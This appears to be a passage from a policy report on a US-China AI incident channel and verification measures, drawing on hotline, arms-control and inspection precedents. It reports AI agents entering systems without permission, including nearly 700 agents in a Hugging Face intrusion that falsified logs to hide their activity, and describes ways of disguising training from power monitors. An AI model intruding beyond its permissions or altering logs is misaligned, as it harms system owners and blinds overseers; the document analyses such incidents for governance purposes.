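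The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a two-day Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the meeting included that understanding. In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). None of these accounts reports that the incident channel had opened. The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the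 G20 summit in Florida.

### What earlier lines and rules achieved

Moscow and Washington set up their 1963 hotline because messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban Missile Crisis. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to give his telegrams to a messenger and hope that the man went straight to the Western Union office. Leaders later used the hotline to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments did not agree until 1971 to report nuclear weapons accidents over the hotline and to warn each other of planned missile launches. In 1987 they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate round the clock and exchange short notices in a fixed format.

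The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military telephone line since 2008. The military line reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, is said to have assured his counterpart that he would call before any attack. But Beijing ignored the crisis lines when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Ruhl writes that Beijing has a history of doing so.

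A new line would not solve that problem, because Beijing chose not to answer. A government has more reason to avoid a call when it would have to explain its own actions than when the caller is admitting an accident. An AI channel will therefore probably work better for volunteered warnings than for awkward questions, although it needs to carry both.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how warships and aircraft should behave near each other, so it could prevent collisions as well as explain them. Naval officers met every year to review what had happened. The US National Security Commission on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has cited the 1972 agreement as a successful model. Their praise is only modest evidence that the agreement worked. Even a sharp fall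 in collisions would be hard to credit to the rules alone, since the superpowers were improving their relations in other ways that year.

The precedents support the idea that a channel reduces misreading and, less strongly, that rules of conduct reduce accidents. Ruhl cautions that the hotline's benefit in a crisis is hard to measure, because governments keep most of the messages secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line. The precedents do not suggest that a channel or rules would slow development. The United States kept adding intercontinental missiles for several years after the hotline opened. Some American supporters see an advantage in leaving American AI development unconstrained, and the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends crisis channels partly for that reason.

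### Which events to report

Experts have suggested different triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Both spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Xiao's longer list includes unexpected behaviour by advanced models and warnings about weaknesses in AI systems.

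Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. That distinction is useful in an investigation but hard to apply in the first hours, when even the developer may not know what its agent was doing or whether somebody had hijacked it. The trigger should therefore be something officials can observe, such as an AI system entering, changing or disrupting a computer system in the other country without permission. The sender can add the cause later. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline on which officials could describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. The last label may be the most useful, because it lets a government send a warning before it knows the cause.

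Some events need a warning even when neither government's systems are involved. If criminals stole a powerful model, or a model from a third country started breaking into power grids, both countries could suffer and each might suspect the other. Incidents involving physical military systems probably belong in a different channel. If an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, the two countries' military commanders would need to talk to each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend adapting the existing defence channels for such cases.

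### How serious and how soon

A threshold based only on damage would miss some of the events most easily misread. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened any individual's records in the Australian Medicare portal, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under Chan's test the breach might not have called for a warning, but a Chinese ministry would still have wanted one if a foreign AI agent had entered its health system.

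The two sides could instead vary the threshold by target. Any unauthorised entry into a government network, a hospital, a power grid or a military system would require a notice, whatever the damage. Incidents in other systems would require one only if they caused serious harm. This would produce more notices, which would take up staff time and might make officers less attentive. But officers who regularly handle small incidents get to know the procedure and each other before a large one occurs.

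Incidents that involve nuclear command systems need the fastest handling, and Sisson argues that news of them should quickly reach both leaders. Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) explains that some conventional and nuclear command networks overlap, so an intrusion into one could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The US nuclear policy of 2022 also left room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A one-day deadline would be too slow for such an intrusion, so the duty officer should send a warning within minutes, even if it is incomplete.

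For other incidents, the harder question is when the time limit for a warning should begin, because companies rather than governments run most advanced AI systems. OpenAI notified the Australian government twelve weeks after the breach in Australia. If the company had not told the US government either, a US promise to warn China within hours of learning about an incident would have achieved nothing during those weeks.

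The agreement therefore depends on a second deadline, set in domestic law. Triolo says both governments would have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could settle when to notify each other. Al-Sayed describes American oversight as light and largely voluntary, and notes that some of the recent intrusions became known only because companies reported themselves. Without a legal duty to report, the speed of the channel would depend on how willing a firm is to come forward when it may be worried about lawsuits and its share price.

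### Who answers

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies and universities know most about advanced AI, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. A diplomat on the line could not tell a minor fault from a spreading intrusion, and an engineer could not promise that the United States had not ordered an attack.

The channel's American architect, Bessent, runs the Treasury, which has access to the president but is not an obvious place to station technical staff overnight. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has the technical knowledge but no role in military crises. Responsibility for AI and national security is also spread across the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. Unless the United States names one office, Chinese officials may not know whom to call, and a message may wait while agencies argue over who should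 reply.

Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller mechanism later. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, with a coordinating group and subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. They model it on the regular talks between the US and Chinese armed forces on safety at sea, and conclude from such cases that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The two proposals complement each other, since the contacts could start work within weeks and the standing group could agree on definitions and review past incidents.

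Whichever office runs the channel, its duty officers need permission to send a first notice without waiting for a minister's approval. They also need a list of people at each large laboratory who can answer the phone at night and stop a system.

### Whether a message is genuine and whether it is true

A forged warning could cause a crisis, and software can now imitate voices, so written messages over a dedicated encrypted link are safer than telephone calls. The two offices could exchange the encryption keys in person, send test messages every day and confirm any urgent notice over a second line. Each incident should have its own number, so that nobody mistakes a correction for a report of a new event.

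A message that really comes from the other government can still be false, because that government could attack on purpose and then report an accident. Suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion and think it is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Washington promptly reports 90% of real accidents and would send a false notice after 10% of attacks. The chance that the intrusion was an attack then falls from 50% to 10% if a notice arrives and rises to 90% if none does.

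The figures change considerably if American companies discover and report only 20% of accidents. A notice then lowers the chance that an intrusion is an attack to 33%, while silence leaves it at 53%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show the value of a dependable channel. They also show its main hazard, which is that silence looks more suspicious the more reliable the warnings have been, even when a company has simply failed to notice an escaped agent. A government that finds an intrusion should therefore be able to ask about it, and the other side should have to answer by a deadline, if only to confirm that it is looking into it.

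### What the receiver does and what the sender may withhold

The receiver should first confirm that the message has arrived. Confirmation should not imply that the receiver accepts the explanation, or officials will delay it while they decide what they believe. The receiver should then preserve its own records of the intrusion and report what it can see. It should be free to block the intruding system at once, but counterattacking the source is riskier. Jiang and Sisson's group warned that a defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country might read the response as a deliberate attack. The agreement could require a person to approve any action outside the receiver's own networks.

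The sender has good reasons to withhold some information. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender can reasonably leave out the model's design, its test scores and the purpose of the experiment. But the receiver needs to know which of its systems the agent entered, when, from which internet addresses, whether the agent is still running, and whether it copied data or left itself a way back in.

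The hardest decision is whether to share the agent's method of entry. If the agent guessed a weak password on a Chinese server, Washington loses nothing by explaining it. If the agent found an unknown flaw in software that both countries use, a full description would help Beijing attack American computers until the flaw was fixed. The sender could immediately explain how to block the attack and provide the details after the fix.

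Secrecy also protects the company that made the mistake. Al-Sayed worries that talks between governments push corporate accountability aside and hide failures that are the developer's responsibility. To reduce that problem, the two governments could keep an incident confidential only while they contain it and then publish a short account.

### An example from first alert to closure

The example moves the Medicare breach from Australia to a Chinese province. An American company's agent is taking part in an internal exercise, as OpenAI's agent was, when it enters restricted pages of a provincial health portal. The example also borrows from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which, according to VOA's report on the planned channel, nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The times are illustrative.

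| Time after discovery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | The company notices the intrusion, stops the exercise and copies its records. |
| 2 hours | The company reports to the American contact office and names an engineer who will stay on call. |
| 4 hours | Washington sends a first notice. An AI agent entered the portal, the company has stopped it, the government did not order the operation, and the cause is under investigation. |
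| 4 hours 15 minutes | Beijing confirms receipt, blocks the addresses and preserves the portal's records. |
| 24 hours | Beijing reports traces of the same agent on two further servers. |
| 30 hours | The company finds that the agent altered its logs. Washington corrects the notice and supplies more addresses. |
| 7 days | Both sides report no new activity. Washington explains how the agent got in. |
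| 30 days | Washington sends a written account, and both offices close the incident. |

The notice sent at four hours is right that nobody ordered the intrusion but understates its extent. How much harm this mistake does depends on the wording. If Washington had assured Beijing that the agent touched only one server, that assurance would have looked like a lie once two more were found, and Chinese officials would have had reason to doubt the claim that nobody ordered the intrusion. A notice should therefore separate what the company has confirmed from what it has only read in its own logs. The sender also has to correct mistakes quickly, even those the other side has not found.

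An exaggerated warning also does harm. If the first notice had warned that the agent might be able to alter patient records throughout the province, hospitals might have disconnected their systems and postponed operations for nothing. After two or three such warnings, officials would start waiting for confirmation before acting, even when a warning was correct.

If the delay were as long as it was in Australia, the notice would arrive twelve weeks after the breach. If the province's technicians found the traces in the third week, the Ministry of State Security would have nine weeks to draw its own conclusions. Because the two countries spy on each other, it might search for other American intrusions, find real ones, and treat the health portal breach as part of a campaign. It might approve an intrusion in reply. When Washington finally reported an accident, the explanation would look like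 a cover story prepared after getting caught. A truthful notice would still be worth sending, because otherwise Beijing would learn the truth from a newspaper.

Containing an incident may require more cooperation than exchanging notices. Xiao reported that Hugging Face contained its intrusion with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. A victim may therefore depend on technology from the other country. In the example, Chinese technicians might want to ask the company's engineer directly how the agent behaves when blocked. The contact offices could arrange such a call and keep a record of it.

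The two governments should be able to close the incident once the agent has stopped, each side has answered the other's factual questions and the written account lists any points still in dispute. They should not have to agree on who was at fault. They can discuss the disputed points at the next regular meeting, along with why the company's monitoring failed to detect the agent when it first left the exercise.

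## Declaring work and letting the rival check it

An incident channel is used only when something has gone wrong. The rest of the time, each government has to judge the other country's laboratories from their publications, its spies' reports and its own fears. Seeing more of the laboratories' ordinary work could correct some of those judgements, but in a close and decisive race it could also tempt both sides to hurry.

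The 2023 workshop that Shoker and colleagues wrote up proposed seven kinds of measure:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model, transparency and system cards, in which developers document a model
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people recognise AI-made material
- collaborative red teaming, in which the parties attack a model together to find its weaknesses
- table-top exercises, in which officials play through an imagined crisis
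- sharing of datasets and evaluations

Of these, the cards, joint red teaming and shared evaluations give a rival the most insight into a developer's work. The list omits site inspections, although Shoker and colleagues discuss verification and expect states to resist revealing the full extent of their capabilities. The table includes more intrusive means, roughly in order of the access they require.

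| Means | What the rival sees | What stays hidden | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documentation | A released model's tested abilities and known faults | Unreleased models and any test the developer leaves out | Hints about which dangerous abilities are within reach |
| Formal declarations | Agreed facts, such as chips owned and large training runs | Whatever the form omits or the declarer falsifies | The growth of the whole programme, once the rival compares several years |
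| Exchanged researchers | How colleagues work and what they find difficult | Projects closed to visitors | Unpublished methods, and the names of people worth recruiting |
| Company laboratories abroad | Local talent and research habits | The host country's military work and its companies' private models | Know-how that staff take to their next employer |
| Visits | Buildings, equipment and staff on one day | Work that the host has paused or moved | Site layout, suppliers and security routines |
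| Inspection of data centres | Number and type of chips, power use and perhaps the work they do | Other sites, and software unless inspectors get deeper access | Model weights, code, customers' data and physical weak points |

### Published documents and formal declarations

A system card describes what a model is for, where it fails and what red teams found. It need not contain anything that would help a rival copy the model, so companies publish these cards without any agreement. But a foreign government can rarely check whether a card is accurate. Shoker and colleagues point out that the cards often document the base model, while outsiders can use only a version with further safety training. A rival state may also want to exaggerate or understate its model's abilities.

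Testing each other's models would partly solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests for false statements. The two companies are competitors, but they share a government and a legal system. If the United States and China tested each other's models, each side would also learn which attacks work on the other's products. Testers might therefore report only the kinds of weakness they found until the developer had fixed them.

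A formal declaration lets the side receiving it help choose the questions. The longest trial of declarations without inspectors is under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned developing or holding biological weapons since 1975. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they widened the exchange. Each return is due by 15 April and covers high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. The convention has no inspectorate, although Shoker and colleagues name it among treaties with third-party verification. Negotiations to create an inspectorate collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

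Many members do not send the forms. In 2010 about 70 of the 163 members did. Participation passed half in the early 2020s, but dozens of governments still did not send them each year. A small support unit in Geneva circulates the forms but does not assess them, and many are available in only one language.

False returns did more damage than missing ones. The Soviet Union began sending returns in 1987, when it was running a vast biological weapons programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its returns listed some of the institutes involved but did not mention weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of those institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British teams visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts denied it. In its 1992 return,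 Russia admitted to a past offensive programme but omitted much of what Western governments had learned. Later mutual visits dwindled and then stopped in the mid-1990s amid disputes over access, especially to military sites.

The returns gave other governments specific claims to compare with the accounts of defectors and visitors, though nobody could have uncovered the programme from the returns alone. An AI declaration should therefore ask for facts that another source could confirm or contradict, rather than a promise to develop AI responsibly. These facts could include the number of advanced chips in each large data centre, the start date of each training run above an agreed size, and the dangerous abilities a developer tested for.

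Yearly declarations would also be too slow. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after government testers examined its predecessor. The two governments could instead declare each large training run when it starts and each major model before its release, and use a yearly summary to catch omissions.

### Researchers, laboratories abroad and joint papers

A visiting researcher learns things that declaration forms don't cover, such as which experiments failed and which problems local colleagues consider solved. The visitor can tell people at home that a frightening rumour is false, but may also take home an unpublished training method. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to institutions it associates with China's military.

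Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. In 2015 four of its researchers introduced residual networks, a design that made it possible to train much deeper neural networks. Developers in both countries soon adopted it. The laboratory gave an American company a close view of Chinese research and talent. It also trained people who later built up Chinese AI companies, which American critics of the laboratory count as a loss. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated the laboratory's future and had restricted its work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media.

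Such a laboratory has a basic weakness as a confidence-building measure. What the staff learn belongs to Microsoft, and officials in Washington may never hear it or may discount it because the company has business in China. A laboratory in Beijing also does not give Microsoft access to Chinese competitors' unreleased models. There is no good evidence that the laboratory has made either government less afraid of the other's AI programme.

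Joint papers are easier to count. Stanford University's AI Index found that the yearly number of AI papers with authors in both America and China roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only about 2% in 2021. Wired found that about 140 of the nearly 5,300 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That is roughly 3%, much the same share as the year before. Cooperation has therefore survived, at least among academics. But the leading companies publish little about how they train their best models, so joint papers reveal little about the systems that worry rivals most.

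The official framework for exchanges has become narrower. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. That December the governments agreed on a new version, which runs for five years from the lapse, covers only basic research and excludes AI and other critical and emerging technologies. The new version also has stronger provisions on researchers' safety and reciprocal access to data. Universities and companies can still work together without the agreement, but government laboratories would probably need a separate arrangement to exchange AI safety researchers.

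### Visits and overflights in Europe

Armies have more experience than AI laboratories with receiving visitors from a rival. The Stockholm rules of 1986 grew into the Vienna Document, which European states adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the CSCE. Members exchange data on their forces every year, accept visits to check it, and announce military activities involving 9,000 or more people. A member worried about unusual activity can demand an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply, as Motolko Help's *The Baltic states activated the risk reduction mechanism of the Vienna Document* explains.

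The system broke down in stages. In 2021 Ukraine asked Russia to explain the forces gathering near its border. Russia said it had no obligation to answer but let a Swiss team inspect areas in Voronezh and Belgorod, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). Early in 2022 Russia stopped accepting inspections and visits, citing COVID-19. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia then demanded an explanation from Belarus, where Russian and Belarusian troops were holding a joint exercise. Belarus attended the resulting meeting on 14 February but denied that the procedure applied, according to its OSCE delegation's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022). Ten days later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

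In January 2023 Russia told the other members that it would not supply that year's data. It blamed the Czech Republic for suspending its own commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine for refusing to take part (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023)). Fifty countries had supplied theirs by February (Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023)). Russia reportedly said it was not renouncing its obligations (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023)).

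No exchange of information could have honestly reassured Ukraine, because Russia was preparing to attack. Russia's refusals were still informative. Zagorski, in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, compares such measures to a canary in a coal mine, because a state that starts to dodge them gives its neighbours extra warning. For AI, this warning would depend on a regular schedule. If Chinese engineers toured an American data centre every spring, a cancelled tour would be a warning sign, whereas a refusal of a one-off request could have many causes.

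Information can also fail to reassure a rival when trust is very low. In November 1983, a NATO exercise that simulated limited nuclear war greatly alarmed Soviet defence officials, despite calming messages and intelligence. Zagorski warns that officials who expect the worst may treat any notice as part of a deception. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, found little sign that the Cold War measures persuaded the two blocs of each other's good intentions. He blames hard bargaining that left transparency incomplete, rules that did not keep up with technology, and a focus on what an adversary could do rather than what it intended.

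The last of these problems could be worse in AI. Chip counts and test scores measure capability, and the same model may defend a country's networks or attack another's. States can also follow the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. Hughes mentions complaints in 1989 that Soviet units used special names during exercises, making it hard for observers to tell which regiments they were watching. A laboratory could do the same by declaring one model under several code names, so each model would need a permanent identifier.

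The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's entire territory at 72 hours' notice. It limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Personnel from the observed country flew on board. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which mattered most to countries without good satellites. Members made more than 1,500 flights.

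The United States accused Russia of illegally restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border, and left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia then demanded assurances that America's allies would not pass their pictures to Washington, and left in December 2021. Agreed limits on the cameras had kept the flights acceptable for almost two decades, but could not settle disputes over where the aircraft could fly or who could see the pictures. An agreement on AI inspections would need rules on where inspectors could go and who could see their findings.

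### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil went further and inspected each other's nuclear plants. In the 1980s both were developing uranium enrichment outside international safeguards, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil privately that it could enrich uranium before announcing it publicly, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. That year President Raúl Alfonsín invited his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to the sensitive enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney returned the invitation in 1988. The two countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency through a further agreement. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

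The joint agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. They check each country's records of its nuclear material by measuring the material, which need not reveal how the machines work. At its enrichment plant in Resende, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges to hide their design. International inspectors objected in 2004, then agreed with Brazil on a compromise that let them verify the flow of uranium without fully seeing the machines.

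The arrangement has lasted for more than three decades, but its success may be more a result of better relations than a cause of them. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries by 1985, and neither country had built a bomb. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) proposes that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible, which would fit this history. It is more certain that inspectors could check what went in and out of a plant while its owner kept the process secret, although uranium is much easier to measure than software.

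### Why states refuse access that could benefit them

Few rivals have agreed to inspect each other as Argentina and Brazil did. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off, which can prevent agreement even though both sides save money if neither arms. Access wide enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side can use in a war or an arms race. They argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the rarity, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

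They set out the argument as a model in which one state may secretly arm and the other watches. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, the first state has no reason to cheat when

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ (tau) is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which a cheater would lose. G is the advantage of having the new weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

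Faster technology calls for much closer monitoring. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch about 44% of unfinished efforts. If that chance rises to 15%, monitoring has to catch about 76%.

The equation sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting side learns so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

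Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces and to the security service that had concealed the weapons. That service also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

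Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Satellites later made some Soviet-American arms limits possible without inspectors.

Verifying limits on mobile missiles required inspectors. The United States first proposed access "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, its negotiators devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

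The cases show that officials in very different settings worried about the trade-off, but they do not show that it decided every negotiation. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite secrecy instead. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their study account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

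Their theory is about limits on weapons, and confidence-building measures differ from these in two ways. A country that has accepted no limit can admit to a large training run without confessing to a violation, so it has less reason to lie and its rival can tolerate looser checks. But neither side saves the cost of an arms race, so the benefits are smaller and neither will expose many secrets in return. The measures most likely to last are therefore those that reveal very little secret information.

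### Proving the size of a training run

Suppose an American company declares a training run and Beijing wants proof of its size, measured in arithmetic operations. The company must not reveal the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copied them would have the model. It also wants to hide its training method.

Counting a site's chips gives a rough upper limit on the computation any run there could use. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them could perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 in 100 days. That is just under 10^26, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order briefly required developers to report a model. An inspector who counted the chips and confirmed that nobody had added more could therefore calculate the limit without seeing any code. The limit would be about twice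 as high if the company used 8-bit numbers.

A chip count puts an upper limit on how much computing the company could have done but doesn't show how much it did, and for a site with 100,000 chips that limit would be too high to be very useful. Usage is also hard to infer precisely from power meters. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the number format, the voltage and the data, all of which the operator controls.

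*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this problem on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. If a machine could perform 100 units of work in some period, a power meter alone could not, in the worst case, rule out 116 hidden units on top of the declared work. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work can run in a faster number format than the declared work. Perhaps no single schedule could meet all the assumptions behind that worst case, but one designed to evade detection did hide at least 41 units. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the most that could stay hidden fell to about 6 units under the tightest restrictions the paper considered.

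To check the work, inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training run and compare the results with saved copies of the model. They would need the weights, the data and the code, which brings back the original problem of exposing the company's secrets. A small computing cluster that both countries have examined, and that neither can open alone, might solve this. The company would load its files and the cluster would repeat the chosen stretches. Like the missile sensor, it would reveal only one agreed fact, in this case whether the results matched.

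Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list building such clusters among the unsolved engineering tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related device, a network tap that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a site. A trusted cluster could later match the fingerprints with the original data without showing that data to the inspectors.

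Repeating a large training run exactly is also difficult because the software that makes such runs fast does not always produce identical results. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace repetition, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

By Coe and Vaynman's standard, an agreement that depended on an exact total would fail for now, because proving the total would require access that exposes the weights. An agreement to declare chip numbers and a ceiling for each site could work. If the company declared a run of 5 × 10^25 operations at the site with 10,000 chips, Beijing could confirm that the run was no larger than about 8.6 × 10^25 in 16-bit arithmetic. It could not confirm that the run reached 5 × 10^25, so a company could still exaggerate.

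### What inspectors could check in 2026

Site visits are the most mature option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and leave gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as somewhat less established and less invasive. A newer method estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip responds to signals from trusted computers. It requires no visits, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

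A declaration is worth little if a country can hide another data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly find sites with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips or more, if nobody is hiding them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test with satellite images, a classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 100 H100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and looks like ordinary commercial equipment.

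A government could hide even a site with 100,000 chips, although doing so would be difficult. Ownership records help to narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest. Researchers could probably identify the owners of many of the others, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, far more than a secret training run would need.

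At a known site, a power meter can detect training more reliably than it can measure how much is happening. Training usually alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter outside the operator's control would catch at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, an operator using the disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to train a model equally well.

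These detection rates come from simulated power data, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm. The method still suits a CBM because the meter needs no access to the chips or the software. A host might object that years of power data would reveal when its company trains and how busy its services are. To limit this, the two sides could have the meter report only whether it detected training in a given week.

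People may be the most useful source of evidence in the near term. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters, but they expect that a determined state could get around these until researchers have made substantial progress. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews require little new technology, and a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme after years of false declarations. But it is unclear how well these methods would work against a government that can punish employees and their families.

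Checks on large computing sites also miss some important work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that better algorithms let developers do more with a small number of chips, and that developers can combine several small sites for one training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that improvements in training data can make a model more dangerous and are hard to detect. A country could therefore declare its chips honestly and still surprise its rival with a better method.

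The United States and China could start with checks that inspectors can already carry out. Each could declare its large data centres and volunteer one for a trial, perhaps an older site with no frontier models on it. Visiting engineers would count the chips, install a power meter that both sides had examined and return at agreed intervals. The trial would test whether the two sides can agree on a chip count, protect a meter from tampering and resolve a false alarm. They would need to do all three in any later inspection of a more sensitive site, though the trial itself would reveal little about either country's most advanced work.

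### What neither side would declare

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to newer standards that do not share the flaws. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research.

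China would have good reason to want the missing details. It cannot tell whether American agencies are already using the weaknesses to read its messages, and the dates would show how long they could have been doing so. But if the companies named the algorithms, Chinese researchers would know where to direct their own models while many American systems were still exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish replacing the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Describing the method would also reveal something about the abilities of unreleased models. A Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery would have equally strong reasons to keep quiet.

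Inspectors could confirm that a company had run a model on a cluster of a certain size, but they could not prove that no intelligence agency had used the result. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, reassuring Beijing would take more information than the United States could safely give.

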